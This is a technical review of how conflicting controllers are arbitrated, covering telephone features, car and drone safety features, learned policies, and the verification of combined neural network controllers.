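Exploring the alternatives takes time. Reiff-Marganiec measured how long a 450 MHz computer took to build all the message sequences when several features answered one event. The feature counts include the basic call software. The sequences form a tree because many begin with the same messages.

| Features | Nodes in the tree | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 162 | 0.06 seconds |
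| 5 | 6,810 | 3.76 seconds |
| 6 | 866 | 0.52 seconds |
| 7 | 44,066 | 32.24 seconds |

The five features took longer than the six because the size of the tree also depends on how many messages each feature sends. Discarding bad sequences during construction cut the time for seven features to 18.96 seconds. An inefficient lookup that a better program could avoid took all but 1.4 seconds of that. A modern computer would be much faster, but the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the number of features.

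More fundamentally, the manager can undo only changes inside the software. The method assumes that features have side effects only on a few known variables, such as whether a line is busy. Once the manager has committed to a sequence, it cannot go back.

Even some telephone conflicts escape detection for this reason. Suppose A forwards all calls to B, and B forwards all calls to A. In an office exchange with one manager, both forwards happen before the manager commits, so it can detect the loop. In the public network, A's exchange commits to the first forward before B's exchange begins the second. Each manager forwards the call, and neither detects the loop.

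A car cannot use rollback on its real brakes, because it cannot undo the resulting change in its position and speed. An arbiter for a car can therefore try out alternatives only in a model of the car, and errors in the model can lead it to choose badly.

### Negotiating agents and what companies deployed

In negotiation, a software agent represents each feature and exchanges proposals with the other agents until they find a goal that all of them accept. Griffeth and Velthuijsen considered letting the agents negotiate directly, having a negotiator suggest solutions based on past cases, and letting an arbitrator decide. They concentrated on the version with a negotiator.

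Other researchers had the agents write to a shared data area called a blackboard. In Amer and colleagues' version, each agent rates how desirable a goal is on a scale from 0 to 100 and adjusts its ratings as the call progresses. When events conflict, the system carries out the one with the highest rating. The method depends on honest ratings, but competing companies have a reason to rate their own features highly.

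Negotiation can produce compromises that a table would not contain, but features in the existing networks could not easily communicate with each other. To support negotiation, companies would often have had to change the network's architecture.

Few of these designs reached customers. Mitel used a blackboard in its MediaPath product, and researchers built negotiation into an experimental platform called the Touring Machine but published no conclusive results. Calder and colleagues found no other industrial implementations. Most feature managers remained academic prototypes, and the closest to a real system was DESK, the test system that Marples used. The reviewers guessed that designers could still handle most problems by hand and that changing the architecture cost too much.

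### Fixed priority

A bad decision about a physical system can injure people. *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions* (Bocovich and Atlee, 2014) mentions the 2010 Toyota Prius, whose software controllers for braking features interacted badly, which reduced drivers' ability to brake and led to several crashes and injuries.

The simplest arbiter for a physical device ranks the features and obeys the highest one that currently has a request. Zave, Cheung and Yarosh (2015), in *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things*, apply this to devices in the home. Their main example is a front door lock with four features:

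- Electronic operation locks or unlocks the door when someone uses the panel beside it. It has the highest priority.
- Hands-free entry unlocks the door when a resident's car arrives.
- Intruder defence locks the door when sensors detect a possible intruder behind the house.
- Night lock keeps the door locked at night. It has the lowest priority.

Suppose a resident unlocks the door at night. Electronic operation requests "unlocked" for one minute, which overrides the night lock. When the request expires, the night lock locks the door again. During the day, there may be no other request when the minute ends, in which case the door stays unlocked. This prevents it from locking while someone is still carrying in the shopping.

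The expiry time is essential because a permanent request from the highest-ranked feature would switch off all the others. But no fixed priority order suits every situation. For example, someone can still unlock the door from the panel during an intruder alert, which is right if they need to escape but wrong if they have not noticed the alert.

An arbiter can also use priorities to combine requests that only partly conflict. Suppose three features share a dimmer. The highest-priority feature requests at least 30% brightness, the second at most 50% and the third at least 70%. The arbiter accepts the first request, adds the second because it is compatible with the first, and ignores the third because it conflicts with the second. It can then choose any brightness from 30% to 50%.

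Zave and colleagues restrict their method to devices that can accept a new setting at any time, which excludes devices that must finish one action before starting another.

### A rule for each variable

A ranking of features can produce the wrong result even when every feature works properly, as when soft braking overrode firmer braking in the ambulance example. Bocovich and Atlee avoid this by comparing the requested values instead of the features. Each variable that the features control, such as acceleration or steering, has its own resolver. The resolver applies a rule to all the requests for that variable, such as choosing the lowest, the highest or the average. If the brake's resolver chooses the highest request, the car applies the firmest braking requested, whichever feature requested it.

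The right rule for settling a conflict depends on the variable. Suppose cruise control requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² to reach the driver's chosen speed, while a speed limit feature requests −0.5 m/s² because the car is already above the limit. Using the lowest request slows the car down, whereas using the average, 0.25 m/s², would take it further above the limit. For steering, an average can make sense. Bocovich and Atlee describe one feature that steers right because the car has drifted left in its lane, and another that steers left to reduce swaying. Averaging the two requests takes both into account.

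Writing one rule for each variable takes far fewer decisions than filling in a table of feature pairs. In a case study with 24 car features, which form 276 pairs, Bocovich and Atlee wrote 6 rules. A new feature needs a new rule only if it controls a new variable. The rules do not depend on how a feature works, so they also suit learned policies.

But a rule for resolving conflicts that is usually sensible can cause an accident. If one feature steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their commands takes the car straight into it. The lowest acceleration is normally the cautious choice, but it may be dangerous when the car is merging in front of a lorry. A resolver can use sensor readings as well as the requests, so developers can write exceptions for the cases they anticipate.

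The original design also treats each moment and each variable separately. Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017), in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, extended it in several ways:

- Features request a result, such as a speed, and not a throttle position. A separate control program then works out how to use the throttle or brake. If two features each calculated the best throttle position for their own purpose, a mixture of the two might not be good for either.
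- Resolvers can share information. The safe speed in a bend depends on the steering angle, so the steering resolver decides first and passes its result to the speed resolver.
- The information flows in one direction only, because otherwise each resolver would have to wait for the other. If two variables depend on each other, developers can give them a single resolver or let one resolver use a slightly outdated value.

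The researchers tested this design in a driving simulator with 15 features and three rules. The resolved commands changed smoothly. This matters because an arbiter that jumps between requests could make the car jerk, but smooth commands can still be unsafe.

Some features do not fit the scheme. Anti-lock braking applies the brakes intermittently to keep the wheels from locking, while traction control uses them to stop the wheels from spinning. Because these goals are separate, the features make no conflicting requests for any one quantity, but both use the brake. A general rule such as "the highest request wins" could do harm here, because it would keep the brake on when anti-lock braking tries to release it. Zibaeenejad and colleagues leave such cases to a control program that takes both features into account, so the developers still have to understand this pair.

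### Features that can be overruled

An arbiter's decision also affects what a feature requests next. Suppose cruise control requests more throttle, but the arbiter keeps the car slow because of traffic. A badly designed cruise control might increase its request every second because the car is still below the set speed. When the traffic clears and the arbiter accepts its requests again, the car would surge forward.

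*Conflict-Tolerant Features* (D'Souza and Gopinathan, 2008) proposes specifications that state what a feature should advise even after the system has ignored its earlier advice. An ordinary specification may describe only what happens when the system follows the feature's commands. With conflict-tolerant specifications, the arbiter can follow each feature's advice whenever it is compatible with that of higher-priority features, so the system uses each feature as much as the ranking allows. An overruled feature may still fail to achieve its goal, so the designers must choose a safe ranking.

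In a simpler version of this idea, the door lock system's arbiter reports the lock's actual setting to the features, so each can check whether its request took effect. Zave and colleagues recommend that a feature acting on a person's request cancel that request if another feature overrules it. Otherwise, a request to unlock the door could take effect after the person has gone.

### Weakening both requirements

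A fixed priority satisfies one feature by overriding another. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, look for commands that partly satisfy both. In their main example, a drone is carrying an organ to a hospital when turbulence drains its battery. One feature directs it to land and another to continue. Landing may keep the organ from reaching the patient, but continuing may cause a crash. If the landing feature normally acts when the battery falls below 10%, the arbiter might temporarily lower this threshold to 5%, or lower it to 8% and slow the drone to save power.

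The arbiter needs a way to measure how nearly the drone meets each requirement. The researchers use signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. The symbol □[a,b] means "at every moment from a to b", and ◇[a,b] means "at some moment from a to b". For example, this formula requires the drone to stay above 5 metres for two seconds:

□[0,2] (altitude − 5 > 0)

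The robustness of a requirement is the margin by which the system meets it, and is negative if the system misses it. Suppose the requirement is an altitude of at least 5 metres, and the drone is at 6, 3 and 5.5 metres at 0, 1 and 2 seconds. The margins are 1, −2 and 0.5 metres. For □ ("always"), the robustness is the lowest margin, −2, so the drone misses the requirement by 2 metres. For ◇ ("eventually"), it would be the highest margin, 1.

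The arbiter can weaken this requirement in two ways. If it lowers the limit from 5 metres to 2, the margins become 4, 1 and 3.5, and the robustness rises to 1. If it keeps the limit but applies it only at the first moment, the robustness is also 1. Both changes raise the robustness from −2 to 1, so the degree of weakening is 3. Developers set how far the arbiter may weaken each requirement.

When two features conflict, the arbiter works as follows:

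1. Use a model of the drone to predict its position, speed and battery level under different commands.
2. Search for a series of commands, together with weakened requirements that those commands would satisfy. Choose the solution with the smallest total weakening.
3. Carry out the commands. If there is no solution within the limits, use the command from one of the features.

The search, not the features, normally generates the commands in step 3, so it does not matter how the features work. A feature could be a neural network, provided that someone can write its requirement as a formula.

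Chu and colleagues tested this on two simulated drones. The second must patrol an area while avoiding the map boundary and another drone that is chasing it.

| Requirement | Original | Weakest version allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Land when the battery is low | Below 40% | Below 20% |
| Fly fast enough to deliver the organ on time | No delay | No weakening |
| Keep away from the pursuer | Distance above 10 | Distance above 2 |
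| Move back from the boundary when close to it | Distance above 20 | Distance above 2 |

The researchers created 25 random scenarios for each drone and ran each one four times: twice with weakening, using a different fallback each time, and once with priority for each feature. In both case studies, weakening gave higher robustness on average for the two original requirements. Fixed priority did better on the requirement it favoured but much worse on the other. The comparison somewhat favours weakening, because its search tries to preserve robustness, which was also the score.

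Chu and colleagues expected weakening to better guarantee that the drone would meet at least the weakest version of each requirement, but the worst cases did not support this. In one scenario, the robustness of the boundary requirement fell to −22.26 because the drone had reached a position from which it could not avoid the boundary. The worst result with fixed priority was −46.26. They conclude that priority may be better when one requirement is critical, and give emergency braking as an example of a feature for which even slight weakening is unacceptable.

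Delay is another problem for a car. The search took 0.28 seconds on average, which was fast enough for the drone because its control software issued a new command only every 0.5 seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers about 8 metres in 0.28 seconds, so it would need a simple rule during the search, such as obeying the highest braking request. More complex requirements or models could make the search slower, and the researchers tested conflicts between only two features at a time.

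The weakening can also cause harm if the model is wrong. It calculates battery use from the drone's speed and assumes that the pursuer flies at a constant speed. But in the organ delivery example, the conflict begins because turbulence drains the battery unexpectedly fast. A model without turbulence would overestimate how far the drone could still fly, and the arbiter might postpone the landing until the battery ran out.

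## Which assumptions fail when the controllers are learned?

The methods described so far depend on five assumptions about the features. None held perfectly for telephones or cars, and most hold even less well for learned policies.

| Assumption | Methods that depend on it | With learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| Each component has a specification | Pairwise comparison, model checking | Often only a goal or a training reward exists |
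| A correct component is correct on every input | The general test, the run-alone test | Developers expect occasional errors |
| Behaviour stays fixed after testing | All offline methods, recorded signatures | Retraining changes it, and some controllers keep learning in use |
| Engineers can list the components | Pairwise comparison, tables of conflicts | Mostly holds, but one network may do several jobs |
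| Features do not react to one another's effects | Running features in pairs, recorded signatures | One policy can push the system into states that another never met in training |

### Missing specifications

Developers often use machine learning because they cannot specify what counts as a correct output. Kästner and colleagues argue that this makes combining learned components a feature interaction problem. Without specifications, engineers cannot conclude that a system will work just because each of its components works well.

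They contrast this with a tax program that has one component for income, one for deductions and one for the final report. Each component's output is either right or wrong for the input it received, so engineers can find the faulty component by checking the components in turn. Repairing it may expose other bugs but never makes a correct tax return wrong.

Their main example of the opposite is an image captioning system that Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied in detail. It has three learned components:

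1. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
2. A language model, which has no access to the picture, turns these words into 500 likely sentences.
3. A ranker compares the sentences with the picture and picks the best one.

For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the caption described a teddy bear sitting on a computer. When the researchers corrected the list, the caption got worse. It mentioned a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, because the language model rated a teddy bear with glasses as unlikely.

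To find out how common this was, the researchers paid people to correct each component's output for 1,000 pictures, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and asked people to judge the captions.

| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
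| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the detector helped on the whole, so the teddy bear is an exception. Correcting only the activities didn't help, because the language model often failed to build a sensible sentence from the corrected words. The ranker was the best component to improve, although the system's designers had expected it to be the detector.

Retraining the later components after an earlier one improves does not always keep the whole system from getting worse. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) describes cases in which the improved model leaves the later model with a more complicated relationship to learn and too little training data to learn it. A supplier who improves one policy may therefore make a shared system worse, so engineers need to retest the whole system after every update.

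### Weak specifications in ordinary software

Kästner and colleagues do not consider the problem hopeless, because engineers have long built working systems from poorly specified parts. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021) reports that most highly configurable software has no specification of which features may be combined, or only a partial or outdated one. The study looks for interactions in the source code instead, which would not work for a neural network because its behaviour depends on trained parameters rather than readable code.

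Website plugins show how engineers cope. One plugin replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another replaces ":]" with a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the code that the weather plugin is looking for. Neither developer could have considered every other plugin in advance. Kästner and colleagues recommend three defences:

- **Isolation** limits what each component can affect. Android, for example, prevents apps from reading each other's files.
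- **Default resolutions** settle conflicts that nobody predicted, as a single rule for each variable does in a car.
- **Tests that travel with a component** check its contribution in any system. The weather plugin could come with a test that fails whenever another plugin spoils the forecast.

Isolation cannot help policies that have to share an actuator. Default resolutions suit them better, and tests also still work when the policies are learned. The developers of a braking policy could supply scenarios in which the car must stop, and engineers could rerun those scenarios whenever they install another policy.

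### Policies that are right most of the time

In ordinary software, a single wrong output is a bug. Developers of learned components expect some wrong outputs and judge a component by how often it makes them. Kästner and colleagues point out that 99% accuracy may be disappointing for one task, while 30% is a success for another.

This breaks the general test at its second step, which requires each feature to satisfy its property alone. Engineers can compare failure rates instead. Suppose that, when tested alone, one policy violates its requirement in 1% of runs and another violates its own in 2%. If neither affects the other, at most 3% of the combined runs will violate one or both requirements. A rate of 8% in the same situations would be evidence of an interaction.

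The comparison can miss interactions that are rare or that do some good as well as harm. In the captioning study, correcting the detector raised the overall score but slightly worsened the captions that people had already found satisfactory. Engineers should therefore compare individual cases as well as averages.

### Behaviour that changes after testing

A test result applies only to the version that engineers tested. Most suppliers release new versions at known times, but some controllers change continuously during operation. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one that updates its parameters at every step.

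This controller combines several networks, each using a different random selection of the sensor readings. If a sensor fails, the networks that depend on it become uncertain, and the others have more influence on the decision. All the networks then train on the joint decision. This could help a robot recover from a broken sensor without human intervention. But interference from another policy can also produce unusual readings, and the controller might adapt to the conflict before anyone notices it.

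Even a policy with fixed parameters can behave differently when its neighbours change. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift. They consider a robot that predicts where others will move and keeps a safety margin for errors. To choose the margin, engineers record encounters and note the largest prediction error in each. With 99 recordings and an accepted failure rate of 5%, they set the margin to the 95th smallest of these errors.

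Because the robot now keeps a greater distance than it did in the recordings, the others move differently, and the recorded errors no longer justify the margin. Binny and Dixit therefore make new recordings with the new margin, recalculate it and repeat until it stops changing. They prove that the margin settles if each change to it leads to a smaller one. The proof does not guarantee this if the others react more strongly. In simulations with two and three robots, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with similar methods that did not repeat the recordings.

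### Listing the components

The assumption that engineers can list the components holds up better than the others. A mobile network operator normally knows which xApps it has installed, even if it does not know how they work. Listing every combination that might occur is harder. Apel and colleagues note that no overall model of the valid combinations exists when people develop features separately and combine them as needed.

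Machine learning adds a different difficulty because developers can choose not to divide a task into separate features. The Apollo driving system contains 18 learned models, according to Kästner and colleagues, but other researchers have trained a single network to turn sensor readings directly into steering commands. If one network both follows the lane and avoids obstacles, there are no separate features to compare, and a conflict between the two goals looks like an ordinary error by the network.

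### Unfamiliar states

A policy learns what to do in the states that occur during its training, and its commands may be poor in other states. This problem is known as distribution shift. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025) expresses it as the difference between the probability of a state *s* under the expert whose behaviour the policy copied and its probability when the policy itself is in control. A second policy on the same actuator also changes how often each state occurs.

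Suppose policy A keeps a car in the centre of its lane by requesting, at each step, a movement that would halve the car's distance from the centre. In training the car always started within 0.4 metres of the centre, so it was never farther away than that. Policy B keeps the car away from parked cars by requesting a movement of 0.3 metres to the left whenever the car is less than 0.5 metres left of the centre. The lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so each policy is safe alone. The arbiter adds their requests.

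| Step | Position left of centre | A requests | B requests | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | No movement | 0.3 m left | 0.30 m |
| 2 | 0.30 m | 0.15 m right | 0.3 m left | 0.45 m |
| 3 | 0.45 m | Unknown | 0.3 m left | Unknown |

At the third step, the car is in a position outside A's training data. If A still requests half the distance back, the car moves to 0.525 metres and remains safe. If A instead steers 0.4 metres to the left, the car ends up at 1.15 metres and leaves the lane. A would perform the same in training either way. Testing A alone from its usual starting positions would not reveal the difference either, because the car never gets that far from the centre without B.

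*A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* (Tatari, 2026) provides some evidence that such failures happen. Tatari trained a steering policy in simulation, with starting positions up to 0.4 metres from the path and heading errors up to 0.10 radians (about 6 degrees). The policy was more accurate on average than a conventional controller that planned ahead with a model of the car. But in 3 of 125 test runs it drifted more than a metre from the path, which the conventional controller never did. All three runs began with the distance and heading error both at their training maximums, a combination that had almost never occurred in training.

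Tatari also averaged the two controllers' steering commands, with about 92% of the weight on the learned policy. The combination failed in the same three runs. The conventional controller could contribute at most 0.031 radians of steering, too little to correct a learned policy that was steering the wrong way at the 0.4-radian limit.

Controllers can cause this problem without sharing an actuator. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a policy to make a simulated humanoid robot walk by controlling its legs and waist while a separate system held its arms still. When that system held one arm out sideways, the robot's tilt quadrupled within two seconds and it fell over. To address this, Bora moved the arms in many ways during training and let the policy observe their positions and speeds. Because the policy responds to the arms' motion regardless of its cause, it can in principle cope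 with any controller that moves them in a similar way. Bora tested this only in simulation, with a single training run.

### Why pairs and recordings are less reliable

Juarez Dominguez's argument that checking a car's safety features in pairs is enough requires a model of what each feature does in every state. Engineers who can only run a learned policy can't see what it does in states that don't occur in their tests.

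In the lane example, suppose policies B and C each request a movement of 0.15 metres, instead of B alone requesting 0.3. With A and either B or C running, the car approaches a position 0.3 metres from the centre, which A's training covered. B and C without A move the car to 0.6 metres and stop. Every pair therefore passes when tested alone. With all three policies running, the car reaches 0.45 metres after two steps, where A's behaviour is unknown.

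Unlike in the three-way interactions between telephone features, all three policies are active throughout, and the third only changes the situation in which the other two act.

Signatures recorded in isolation have the same weakness. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how much a policy's performance depends on another controller. They trained policies to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight. A safety filter, a kind of arbiter, replaced any command that would have broken a limit on position, speed or angle. The highest possible score was 250.

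| How the policy learned | Score without the filter | Score with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 222.1 | 200.2 |
| With the filter and a small penalty for each correction | 31.2 | 214.1 |
| With the filter and a penalty ten times as large | 210.7 | 210.7 |

Recorded alone, the first policy would look better than it is in the complete system, and the second would look useless because it had come to rely on the filter. With the larger penalty, the policy learned to avoid most corrections and did equally well on average without the filter, although its results then varied widely. Training with the filter also helped in tests on a real drone, where the filter was always on, raising scores from 263.5 to as much as 316.1 out of 375.

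Adding a controller after training can raise performance as well as reduce it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied a simulated game in which one four-legged robot tries to reach a line and another defends it. They added a safety filter to four policies that had trained without one. Three of the policies won less often, and the win rate of the best fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, while the fourth policy's win rate rose from 22.3% to 30.6%. The researchers attribute the declines to the policies repeatedly producing commands that the filter had to change. A policy that had trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games.

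*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained with a suitable filter can still reach the best performance possible within the safety limits, so the filter itself need not cause such losses.

### Two agents that follow their own values

Policies can also make each other perform worse in states that were well covered in training. Many learned policies choose actions by their value, which is the total reward expected after taking an action. That total depends on what the other policies do next.

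Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, constructed an example in which two agents each choose twice between action 0 and action 1. Each agent's reward depends only on its own action and the current state, but the next state depends on whether their first actions match. The table gives the rewards.

| State | Agent 1, action 0 | Agent 1, action 1 | Agent 2, action 0 | Agent 2, action 1 |
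|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second step, after matching actions | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Second step, after different actions | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

The agents already have two joint policies to draw on. In the better one, agent 1 first takes action 0 and agent 2 takes action 1, and then both take action 0. The team earns 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287. Now each agent chooses for itself, using the values it learned from these policies:

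1. Agent 1 expects its partner to take action 1. Action 0 would then lead to 33 + 101 = 134, and action 1 to 48 + 36 = 84. It chooses action 0.
2. Agent 2 expects its partner to take action 0. Action 0 would then lead to 56 + 119 = 175, and action 1 to 94 + 59 = 153. It also chooses action 0.
3. The actions match, so the agents do not reach the state that agent 1 expected. Agent 1 can now earn at most 60 and agent 2 at most 119.
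4. The team earns 33 + 56 + 60 + 119 = 268, which is 19 less than before.

Agent 1's learned value was 134, but it received 93. The value was correct when agent 1 learned it, but became out of date when agent 2 changed its action.

The agents' goals do not conflict. If both had taken action 1 at first, the team would have earned 321, and each agent would have received more than it did by following its own values. Neither comparing their goals nor searching for contradictory commands would therefore reveal a problem.

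In the example, the agents do worse than the best joint policy but better than the other one, which earns only 213. The example therefore does not support Zhao and Li's description of the result as worse than every existing policy.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which two agents gathered resources on a small grid, and varied the probability of a collision when both headed for the same cell. Without collisions, agents that chose separately scored 38.8, compared with 31.5 for agents that always switched together to the same joint policy. When collisions were certain, agents that chose separately scored only 7.1, while those that switched together still scored 31.2. Outdated values could explain this drop, but so could the fact that the values left out the penalty for collisions.

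According to Zhao and Li, an agent's values stay valid if its reward and its next state depend only on its own actions. Controllers that share an actuator cannot meet this condition when the actuator's next position depends on all their commands.

### Substitutes for a specification

Engineers can still collect partial information about a learned policy. The simplest kind is a declaration of its effects: which actuators it commands, which quantities it tries to change and which resources it needs. Kästner and colleagues suggest adding this information to model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose and training. A declaration can show, for example, that a smart switch controls a heater's power supply, but not how often the two will conflict. It also omits any effect the developers do not know about.

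Operating limits record the range of conditions in which the policy trained. A runtime monitor can compare them with the current state and warn engineers when the policy is outside that range, as at the third step of the lane example. Tatari proposes giving the conventional controller more weight whenever this happens, but has not tested the idea. The three failed runs suggest that a monitor using simple limits would react late, because each starting value was within its permitted range and only the combination was unusual.

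Engineers can identify some conflicting goals before running the policies by comparing their reward functions, which define what each policy was trained to achieve. For example, one policy may earn reward for throughput and another for saving energy. But this comparison can't reveal conflicts over quantities that the rewards leave out. When Bora removed the penalty for turning the humanoid's waist, the policy held the waist at its 45-degree limit all the time. The robot earned more reward and fell less often than a corrected version, so the usual training statistics didn't reveal the problem. Another controller could not have turned the waist any further in that direction. Value functions add information about expected consequences, but they can become outdated when another policy changes, as in the two-agent example.

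Finally, engineers can observe the policy's behaviour. This can reveal undeclared side effects, but only in the states that occur. Recordings are more useful if the other controllers are running, and engineers need to repeat them when one of those controllers changes. Engineers can also deliberately put the system in states that the policy would not reach on its own. For example, starting the car 0.45 metres from the centre would show how policy A steers there. This is easy with one variable, but the state of the simulated drone had twelve, and testing every combination of ten values for each would take a trillion tests.

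## Can combined neural network controllers be verified?

Verification tools calculate the outputs a neural network can produce over a range of states, whereas a test covers one state at a time. These tools need the network's internal parameters, so a supplier must either share the parameters or run the tools in-house.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise from multi-step verification. Step-wise verification checks whether a policy can choose an unsafe command in a given range of states, while multi-step verification checks whether the policy and its surroundings can reach an unsafe state over time. Step-wise tools are much more mature, but they cannot find conflicts that develop through a car's motion.

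### Following a set of states

The main multi-step method is reachability analysis:

1. Start with the set of all states in which the system may begin.
2. Calculate bounds on the commands the network can give in those states.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate bounds on the states that can follow.
4. Check that none of these states is unsafe.
5. Repeat from the new set until the end of the chosen period.

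Calculating exactly which states a system can reach is usually impractical. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive neurons. Most tools therefore calculate bounds on the reachable states that are somewhat too wide. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) calls such tools sound but incomplete. If there are no unsafe states within the bounds, the system is certainly safe, but if there are some, they may be a false alarm.

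Suppose two tiny networks steer a car, and *x* is the car's distance in metres to the left of the lane's centre.

- Network A moves the car halfway back to the centre. It requests a movement of ½ ReLU(*x*) to the right.
- Network B keeps the car away from parked cars on the right by moving it halfway to a position 0.8 metres left of the centre. It requests ½ ReLU(0.8 − *x*) to the left.

The arbiter obeys B when *x* is at most 0.2 and A otherwise. The car starts between 0 and 0.4 and must never be more than 0.55 metres left of the centre. Because the starting range crosses the arbiter's threshold, the calculation has to split it:

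| Step | Position before | Network obeyed | Request | Calculated position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.2 | B | 0.3 to 0.4 left | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | A | 0.1 to 0.2 right | 0 to 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.2 | B | 0.3 to 0.4 left | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | A | 0.1 to 0.15 right | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.6 | A | 0.15 to 0.3 right | 0 to 0.45 |

The 0.6 in the first row comes from adding the highest position, 0.2, to the largest request, 0.4. But B requests 0.4 only when the car is at 0, and at 0.2 it requests 0.3, so the car ends up between 0.4 and 0.5. After two steps, the car must be between 0.2 and 0.25 or between 0.45 and 0.5, while the calculated ranges cover everything from 0 to 0.6.

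Since 0.6 is over the limit of 0.55, the result is inconclusive after one step, even though the car never breaks the rule. Using smaller ranges of positions helps. The calculation gives 0.35 to 0.5 for positions between 0 and 0.1, and 0.4 to 0.55 for positions between 0.1 and 0.2, both within the limit.

Better tools also track how each request depends on the position, which would remove the error in this example. Some error remains with larger networks, and Marzari and colleagues note that it grows with the number of steps.

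Switching between controllers adds to the work of verification because a range that crosses the threshold splits in two. The single starting range became two in the first step and three in the second. If every range crossed the threshold at every step, there would be more than a million ranges after 20 steps.

Even a successful proof that the car stays within the 0.55-metre limit would not reveal the conflict between the two networks. The car never settles, because A always brings it back below 0.2 and B then pushes it out beyond 0.4, but it never breaks the limit.

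### Single decisions

An annual competition compares step-wise tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 tools, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The problems included networks with up to 138 million parameters. Many problems were easy, though, since a deliberately simple tool solved 1,551.

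The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from Vibecheck, one from α,β-CROWN and 94 from the tool in fourth place. These counts include answers that lacked a valid counterexample. Engineers who need a reliable proof should probably use more than one tool.

The 2026 version of the competition's standard format can describe properties that involve several networks, which earlier versions could not. Engineers could use it to check directly for immediate conflicts between learned policies. For example, they could check whether two networks that receive the same sensor readings ever request braking forces that differ by more than 30.

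Analysing the networks together can give a much more precise answer. When the car is between 0 and 0.8 metres left of the centre, A requests 0 to 0.4 metres to the right and B requests 0 to 0.4 metres to the left. Based on these ranges alone, the requests could differ by anything from 0 to 0.8 metres. Combining the formulas shows that the difference is always exactly 0.4 metres.

This check needs no model of the car's motion, so it may report conflicts in states that the car never reaches, as in the earlier study of hand-written car features.

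Some arbiters can be combined with the policies into a single network. If an arbiter selects the higher of two braking requests *a* and *b*, its output is *b* + ReLU(*a* − *b*). The two policies and the arbiter then form one larger ReLU network, which existing tools can analyse. An arbiter that switches between policies at a threshold is harder to include because its output can jump at the threshold, and ReLU networks can only represent continuous functions.

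One of the competition's benchmarks comes from a database system in which one network chooses the next network to use. To avoid this switch, its designers trained a single larger network to do the whole job. Proofs about the larger network do not automatically apply to the original system.

### Controllers in a closed loop

Progress is slower when the tools have to follow a controller's effects over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks. The networks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows some of the results.

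| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | All four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | Two tools succeeded, in 135 and 412 seconds |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | All four tools succeeded, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Drone holding its altitude | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | One tool took 33 seconds, another took 58 minutes and a third failed |
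| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | Unsolved |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the verification failure on the spacecraft to its safety rule, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set that one tool calculated grew uncontrollably.

Frequent commands also make verification harder. One benchmark controller balances a pole on a cart by issuing a command every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second test has 500 steps. Only one tool proved that the controller works, and only after shrinking the range of each starting value to 40% of the original.

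The robot results suggest that robust training, which updates the network using whole sets of possible states instead of single points, can make a policy easier to verify. It cut one tool's verification time from 412 seconds to 2. Overall, the tools solved almost the same problems as in 2025, although one of them became much faster.

VerticalCAS, which advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, is the benchmark most like a set of controllers with an arbiter. It has nine networks, and the previous advice determines which network gives the next. Two of the three tools that attempted it needed custom code because they do not support multiple controllers. The third checked at each step that every state in its set of states led to the same advice, so it did not have to split the set.

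The tools took less than half a second per case. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the system is safe for two of the four starting rates of descent and allows a near-collision for the other two. But the nine networks all have the same purpose, and only one is used at a time. None of the 12 benchmarks has separately developed controllers with competing goals.

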